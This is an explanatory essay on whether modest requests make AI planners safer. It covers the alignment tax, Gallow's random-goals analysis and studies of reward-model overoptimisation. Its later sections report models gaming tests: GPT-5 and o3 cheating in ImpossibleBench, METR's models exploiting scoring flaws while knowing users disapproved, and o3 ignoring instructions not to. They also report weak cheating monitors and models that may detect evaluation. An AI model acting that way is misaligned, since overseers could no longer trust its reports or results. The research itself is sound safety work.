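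### The alignment tax

In January 2026, Alex Turner published a reply to Bensinger and others who place the danger in the plans themselves. Turner argues that nobody can predict what a powerful AI will do from a list of possible plans without also knowing how it chooses among them, but doesn't argue that powerful AI will be safe.

Turner separates two claims that people often confuse. Instrumental convergence, as the article *Instrumental convergence* describes it, is about goals. Turner coined the term "success-conditioned convergence" for the other claim, that most plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Bensinger's argument is about plans, so the retargetability theorem, which counts goals, doesn't prove it.

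The claim that most successful plans are dangerous depends on how likely we take each plan to be. Bensinger treats short plans as more likely. Turner points out that this weighting is already an assumption about how AI systems choose. A system with an aversion to lying would settle on different plans from one that hates people.

This assumption matters a lot in the hospital example. Suppose we draw short computer programs at random until one takes 105 names off the list. We will probably get one that deletes 105 records, because that takes a single command. If we draw from the managers' proposals instead, we get the Saturday clinic about 95% of the time. The task is the same in both cases, and it is easy, so asking for little may prevent a catastrophe without getting any patients treated.

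Turner then divides the problem between the world and the planner, using the idea of an alignment tax. This is

(best chance of success with any plan) − (best chance of success with a safe plan).

For example, suppose that the hospital's only options are the clinic, the deletions and the software change from the earlier table.

| Names requested | Best chance with a safe plan | Best chance with any plan | Alignment tax |
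|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 105 | 90% | 99.9% | 9.9 points |
| 120 | 0% | 99.9% | 99.9 points |

The circumstances determine how much choosing a safe plan lowers the chance of success, but whether to accept that reduction depends on the planner. With a target of 105 names, a planner that requires safety chooses the clinic and accepts a 10% chance of falling short, while one that considers only success changes the software.

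If a task has no safe solution, as in Turner's example of torturing everyone forever, the danger is in the task. If the tax is zero, any danger comes from the planner. Between these extremes, both the task and the planner contribute to the danger.

A weaker request can reduce how much chance of success a planner must give up to choose the safe plan, but it doesn't make the planner more willing to give any up. A planner that only maximises its chance of success won't sacrifice even a tenth of a percentage point for safety. If the safe plan is just as likely to succeed as a harmful one, the planner still has no reason to prefer it. When the target is to remove at least 100 names, the safe plan and deletions are both certain to succeed, so the planner might choose either.

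Turner's example assumes that the safe planner has a correct test for safety, an advantage that real planners lack. A planner with a flawed test may accept the extra burden of seeking a safe plan and still choose a harmful one.

### Can a count of plans explain the danger?

One commenter objected that Turner had shown only that an AI could in principle favour the rare safe plans, which doesn't tell us whether real ones will. The commenter compared this to trying to trap nearly all the particles of a gas in one of two containers by closing the opening between them. You will almost certainly fail, and a good first explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles look like that. With only 100 particles, the chance of finding at least 90 on the left is less than one in 10¹⁶. A device that tracked each particle and opened and closed the opening at the right moments could in principle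 succeed, but the rarity of such arrangements still explains why you will fail without one.

The commenter had no firm view on whether AI is similar, but thought a count of plans could turn out to be the right first explanation. Turner replied that even if it did, it would be wrong to blame the set of plans instead of the way people generate plans from it.

Counting works for gas because the particles' motion mixes them and nothing sorts them by side. Training, by contrast, makes some behaviour more likely and some less, so the gas analogy is convincing only if training doesn't favour safe plans strongly enough to make up for their rarity. In the earlier example, where the odds favoured grasping plans by a million to one, training would have to make modest plans a million times more likely just to make the odds even.

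Bensinger says that current methods are on track to produce systems that are more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant people, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a good approximation. He argues that people usually trust plans because the plans are weak or because other people made them, and that neither reason will apply to very capable AI. He thinks safety would require an AI that draws from a much narrower set of plans, powerful enough for the task but far less dangerous than most.

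In the comments, several people argued about what "random" means here. One cited research suggesting that ordinary training gives much the same results as drawing neural networks at random until one performs well. This supports Bensinger up to a point, but a random network that performs well isn't the same as a random plan that works. Another commenter noted that preferring short plans is very different from preferring simple models of the world, which then generate the plans, and thought the second preference has more to do with whether an AI thinks like a person.

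Turner accepts that a weaker claim than Bensinger's may be true: if developers optimise an AI hard for success, it may choose dangerous plans by default, largely because there are so many of them. That would still be serious, but it is a prediction about training that experiments can test.

### From chess to cancer

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* applies the argument to curing cancer, a task many people would like AI to do. Its author, who writes as Raemon, presents a partly fictional conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. They imagine asking an AI that only answers questions for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth says that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources in ways that harm people. Describing everything people value takes far more bits than describing how to pursue a goal effectively, so most plans leave out something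 people value.

Raemon asks whether people could read the plans and reject the bad ones. But they might not be able to tell which plans are bad, and they would have to read a great many to find a good one. Wentworth thinks that hardly any of 100 plans would be reasonable, and that people expect about half to be.

Ngo tested this reasoning in the comments by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, such as beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. Ngo granted that the argument might work for taking over the galaxy. It clearly fails for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without harming anyone, and Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. But the argument has the same structure for every task, so something other than its structure must determine whether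 it works for curing cancer.

The guess about mathematics has held up so far. In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, and no disaster followed. So people can fail at a task for more than a century without it being dangerous to give to an AI. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because he had told Ngo that his own view did not rule out an AI that proves hard theorems safely. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021) starts from a similar observation, that AI has met several "grand challenges" with systems far less general than people expected.

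One commenter suggested that a task's safety depends mostly on how easy it is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated, mathematics is hard but isolated, and founding a company is neither easy nor isolated. Ngo agreed that this made sense but asked why the danger should start at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level, and nobody gave a precise answer.

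Someone else described how even chess could become dangerous. A planner that knows about the world outside the game might tell its user to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realises the planner knows about his affair, and loses on purpose. Ordinary chess programs can't do this because they choose only among legal moves. A request can therefore be safe because the planner has few options, not only because the goal is easy. The same is true of a hospital planner that can change the rota but not the list.

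Ngo accepted that a very powerful agent might handle any of these tasks dangerously, but he was asking about the first AI able to do each one. Chess programs became better than people without being able to make long-term plans in the world, and medical research might turn out to be similar. Neither Ngo nor Raemon and Wentworth showed whether it will.

Another commenter gave a more specific reason to worry about real-world tasks. A complete plan for a research project would have to cover every possible result. If a laboratory ran one experiment a week for a year and each could have ten results, the plan would need up to 10⁵² branches. A usable plan would instead leave decisions to something that can react to results as they come in. That decision-maker might be a powerful AI, which people would also have to make safe. The commenter did concede that an enormous amount of fast trial and error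 might cure cancer without such an AI.

The difficulty hardly arises for the hospital's request. A Saturday clinic also needs people to react when a surgeon is ill or a patient doesn't arrive, but the staff already do this as part of their routine.

### Random goals

Bensinger borrows the idea that plans tend to gather resources from the older argument about goals, and philosophers have questioned that argument too. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines the claim that almost any superintelligent agent would seek survival, resources and better technology, and objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail.

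Gallow then considers an agent called Sia, whose desires are random. We have no reason to expect one outcome to satisfy her better than another, and we can't predict how much she wants one from how much she wants another. If Sia makes a single choice between two actions, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one of them is to take over the world.

Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or makes several choices in a row. One is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An uncertain action mixes good and bad outcomes, so its value tends to be near the average, while a more certain action is more often the best option (and more often the worst).

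She also tends to keep her options open. Suppose she can take today's prize or wait and choose one of four others. If she has no other preferences, she will wait 80% of the time, since the prize she likes best is probably one of the other four. Finally, she tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she will choose between two prizes later, and changing her desires now would make her choose the first. If she is equally likely to favour each of the three results (either prize with her present desires, or the first with new ones), she will keep her present desires two times in three.

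Only the last of these biases clearly matches an item on the usual list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even that, arguing that an agent doesn't make a mistake by changing its goal, because it then no longer has the old goal to fail at.

Gallow shows that keeping options open, which may sound like seeking power, can lead Sia to risk her life. Suppose she can either take a safe option that ends a game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Most of her possible strategies begin with a round of roulette, so random desires will usually favour playing.

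Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. One critic replied that Gallow's models contain no actions like gathering resources, and that single choices are irrelevant because instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later. This seems a fair criticism of the result about single choices, but it is less damaging to the results about several choices, where Sia can prepare for what comes next.

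None of this refutes Bensinger. Gallow draws desires at random and asks what Sia would do, while Bensinger draws plans at random and keeps only those that achieve something extremely hard. Many random desires don't lead to anything that hard. But one of Gallow's examples does suit weak requests. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would just delay it.

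### Is a safe request useful enough?

If only easy tasks are safe, a planner that is safe to ask may be unable to do anything important. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he could build a very safe system if saving the world took no more ability than a rock has. He thinks a pivotal act needs abilities that are already dangerous, because people would otherwise have done it themselves. He therefore sees asking a safely weak system for such an act as a contradiction.

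Ngo suggested two acts that might need less power. AI could help governments monitor every advanced AI project, or it could convince world leaders to slow down by producing evidence of the danger. Yudkowsky answered that governments would not agree to enough monitoring, and that AI would not contribute much to it anyway. He thought arguments strong enough to persuade the leaders would amount to superhuman manipulation, one of the most dangerous abilities an AI could have.

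The dilemma arises only if a pivotal act is needed. Ngo complained that posing the problem this way assumes doom from the start, and Paul Christiano doubts that such an act is the only way to prevent dangerous AI. Even if Yudkowsky is right, most requests have nothing to do with saving the world, and a plan that adds five operations a month still matters to the patients who have them.

Reaching a hard goal through a long series of easy requests, each asking for slightly more than the last plan achieved, could still be dangerous because the limits on risk multiply from round to round. If each request can double the risk, twenty requests could raise it about a millionfold. People would need to check each new plan and correct any harm before asking for the next.

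A weak request also makes the alignment tax easier to accept. If the hospital's planner finds no safe way to reach 105, the managers can keep the present routine and still remove 100 names a month. Someone who believes that the world will end unless a pivotal act succeeds has no such fallback, so they have much more reason to choose a dangerous plan with a 99.9% chance of success over a safe one with a 90% chance.

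## What do trained AI systems do with modest targets and imperfect scores?

Researchers can test some of these arguments on language models. They can draw thousands of answers to one question, pick the answer that a proxy scores highest, and check how good it is.

### Where true quality peaks

Asking people to judge that many answers would cost too much, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of this "gold" model's choices between two answers. Then they optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and tracked the gold model's score.

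The gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. If the system picks the best of n answers, the gain in gold score is close to

d × (α − β × d),

and if it learns by reinforcement, the gain is close to

d × (α − β × ln d).

The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

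The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Suppose the peak comes at the best of 1,000 answers. The formula then gives these shares of the largest possible gain:

| Answers compared | Share of the largest gain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 91% |
| 1 billion | 32% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few comparisons, which helps anyone who wants only a small improvement. The last row applies the formula far beyond the range of the experiments, so it is only a rough guide to a planner that compares a billion plans.

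The reinforcement learning curve peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1) from the original model, and going half that distance brings about 85% of the peak gain. But the formula gives an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues think it probably fails for very small departures from the original model, which are the ones a weak request would need.

Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. A modest target score may therefore transfer between methods better than a limit on KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on people's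 preferences without a separate reward model.

One of the test questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model also scored higher than the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because the experiment measures the gap between the two models but not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

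### How much data a proxy needs

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the height of the peak depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then looked for the peak when selecting from up to 8,192 answers.

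The peak rose very slowly, roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the pattern continued, another gain as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on ln M fitted almost equally well. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues derive the same pattern from a simple model in which the true values of answers follow a normal distribution. In standard deviations, the true gain can be no larger than

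√(2 × KL) or √(2 × ln(1 + 2pM)),

whichever is smaller. Here p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the question at hand. A gain of half a standard deviation needs a KL divergence of at least 0.125 nats, while a gain of three needs at least 4.5. They advise developers to let the KL divergence grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this reasoning, a modest request can make do with much less data about what people want. These are limits on the best a planner could do, though, and a badly chosen plan can fall far short of them.

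### Does quality always fall?

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used questions with known right answers, so they didn't need a gold model. From 8,192 answers by a small language model, they took the one that each of four reward models scored highest. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the language model's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | School mathematics | Mathematics and chemistry exams | Advanced mathematics |
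|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | −5.6 | 3.3 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | 4.1 | 7.6 | 15.4 |
| Llama (3 billion) | 12.1 | 25.4 | 41.7 |
| Armo (7 billion) | 13.1 | 16.2 | 21.7 |

Only the weakest reward model made answers worse, and its loss on the exam questions was about as large as the margin of error. In school mathematics, accuracy with this reward model rose and then fell as the number of answers grew. A gentler selection rule, based on the chi-squared divergence, turned the 5.6% loss in mathematics into a 0.9% gain, but it made little difference with the two strongest reward models.

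Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the proxy's error can grow. Taking the best of N answers makes no answer more than N times as likely, so the proxy's average squared error can grow by at most a factor of N, and its typical error by at most √N. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.01 could become 0.1 with 100 answers and 1 with 10,000. This is the worst case, and most of the results in the table are far from it.

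Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Whether or Where?*, pairing 13 reward models with five kinds of task and using each model to choose from up to 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 pairs, the top four answers were on average at least as good as a random one. The other six pairs all involved writing code. In one, correctness peaked when choosing the highest-scoring of two answers, and was 5.9 percentage points lower when choosing from 32. In three others, any selection reduced correctness, by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

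One of these three reward models was Starling-7B, even though Kwa and colleagues had found mostly light-tailed scores in a Starling model of the same size. In Gui and colleagues' tests, the spread of the highest scores did not help predict which pairs would go wrong. Predicting that required some answers whose correctness was already known.

### Finding the peak

Stopping at the peak captures all the available gain, but the peak has to be found first. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes a method for finding it from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. In one test, the researchers took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only about the top 5%. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, a softer selection rule tuned with this method did about 10% better than taking the answer with the highest proxy score.

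The method relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, but the theorem needs an extra assumption. If the top tenth of answers by proxy score are good, the top thousandth are bad and the top millionth are good again, true quality will rise, fall and rise again as the number of answers grows. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which true quality has no more turning points as selection gets stronger than it has across the answers ranked by proxy score.

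They also tested whether stopping early helps on new questions, using half the questions to choose a limit on the number of answers and the other half to measure its effect. In the six bad pairs, the limit raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points on average compared with always taking the best of 32. Across all 65 pairs the gain was only 0.85 points, because most pairs had no problem to fix.

So stopping early worked where it was needed. But in each of these experiments, researchers found the stopping point by measuring true quality. A weak request sets a target on the proxy, and nobody knows in advance whether that target comes before or after the peak in true quality. To find out, the hospital would have to try some plans on a small scale and check how many patients got treatment.

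### Holding a quantity steady

These experiments all search for the highest score within a fixed number of tries. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, instead gave language models goals that require the right amount of something. In some tasks, a model had to keep one quantity at a healthy level over many steps, as a body does with its temperature. In others, it had to manage several quantities at once, or balance goals that have no upper limit.

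The models failed at different points in a run, but they usually followed a similar pattern afterwards. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare it to a runaway optimiser, which keeps pushing for more of something when it already has enough. A hospital planner that behaved like this might remove 105 names a month for a year and then start removing as many as it could.

The cause is less clear. The models might have a general bias towards "more". But language models also tend to continue whatever pattern is in front of them, so a few similar actions in a row could lead to many more without any such bias. The tasks also gave the models a very simplified view of their surroundings. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a system will keep to a modest target just because it understands the target and has met it so far.

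Nobody seems to have published the most direct test of a weak request. Researchers could give a model a task whose score has a known loophole, asking for a result slightly better than an existing one in half the runs and for the best possible result in the other half. They would compare how often the model used the loophole in each half. Without such a test, we have to infer the answer from experiments designed for other purposes.

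### Passing the tests

Programming tasks come fairly close to having a modest target. Passing the tests works like a threshold, because a program gets no extra credit for doing better than that.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions where the two disagreed. No program that followed the instructions could then pass, so every pass was cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks in large software projects, but on only 2.9% of a similar set of short, self-contained problems.

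In some settings, the wording of the request made a large difference, and so did letting the model end the task by asking for a human (the "way out" in the table). The "strict" wording includes an instruction to stop and explain if the model finds a faulty test, and the looser wording doesn't.

| Change | Type of task | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict wording | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
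| Strict wording | Short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict wording | Large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict wording | Large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Way out | Large projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Way out | Large projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Offering a way out had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Letting models try again after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, though it also helped them solve more of the ordinary tasks.

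These tasks resemble the hospital whose operating theatres are already full, where the planner can reach 105 only by deleting patients. Every plan that meets the request is bad, so a low threshold gives no protection if it can't be met honestly. Allowing the answer "I can't do this properly" helped a great deal with the two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3. The hospital's managers could likewise let the planner return no plan.

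The rates don't measure how often models cheat when an honest solution exists, because Zhong and colleagues removed all the honest solutions. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes AI models cheating on tasks that were possible to complete. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave the models tasks in software development and AI research. It had first tested the tasks on people to make sure the instructions were clear. Some models got impossibly high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring or the set-up. When METR asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them and showed they knew users would not want them.

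A clever planner would probably know what the hospital's managers mean by a shorter list, but it might not act on that knowledge. In METR's examples, systems knew what was intended and pursued the score anyway. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reports a similar pattern in a small comparison of five models. OpenAI's o3 gamed its tasks most often, frequently even after instructions not to, but small changes to the set-up affected the results a lot.

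### When the check is exact

Strong search causes much less trouble if no wrong answer can pass the check. Suppose a mathematician asks a team of AI agents for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written so that a computer can check every step. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

A proof checker accepts a step only if a fixed rule of logic allows it. If the checker works properly, the acceptable set contains only correct proofs. It then makes no difference which proof the agents return, how many they tried, or whether they were only trying to pass the check.

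Programming tests are also automatic, but unlike a proof, which covers every case, they usually try a program on a limited number of examples. A program can pass every test and still fail on another input. The models in *ImpossibleBench* could also read and change the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

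A proof checker needs similar protection. The agents must not be able to alter the checker, add assumptions or change the statement they are supposed to prove. Someone also has to write the statement correctly. This is fairly easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line.

The hospital can't define "nobody is worse off" in one line. A computer could check exactly whether any surgeon is booked in two theatres at once, but that check wouldn't detect that the clerk no longer has time to phone patients. A longer list of conditions would catch more problems, but a proof would only show that the plan meets them in a model of the hospital, and the model might also leave out the clerk.

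A faulty proof does no harm before mathematicians check it, and they can throw it away if it fails. But the managers may learn what is wrong with a plan only after they have carried it out, when some patients have already missed their treatment. Even in mathematics, the check covers only the answer, not what the agents do with their computers while they look for it.

### Planners stronger than their judges

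In the experiments with gold models, the judge was at least as large as the system it judged. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to judge language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion. The larger language model did not overoptimise more than the smaller one, which is mildly encouraging, but two sizes are too few to show a trend. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to judge answers from a 4-billion-parameter model. The worry about powerful planners concerns the opposite case, where the planner understands its plans better than anyone who checks them.

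The searches were also fairly weak. Taking the best of 60,000 answers applies about 16 bits of selection and taking the best of 32 applies 5, compared with 30 for the best of a billion. Gui and colleagues prove that tests on a limited pool of answers can't rule out a fall in quality when choosing from a larger one. The result of picking one answer in a billion depends on how good the top billionth of answers are, and a sample of 32 will almost never include one of those.

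Better judges would help, but judging gets harder as the work gets more complicated. When Zhong and colleagues used language models to look for cheating, the models caught 86% to 89% of it in the short problems but only 42% to 65% in the large projects. The researchers could measure this because they had built the tasks so that the only way to pass was to cheat. Nobody can do that with a plan for a real hospital, so if a planner fooled everyone who checked its plan, the records would show a success.

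A capable system may also notice when people are testing it. Language models sometimes comment during a test that they seem to be in one. If a planner can tell trials from real use, it might meet a hundred modest requests honestly in trials, and the managers would still not know what it would do with their waiting list.
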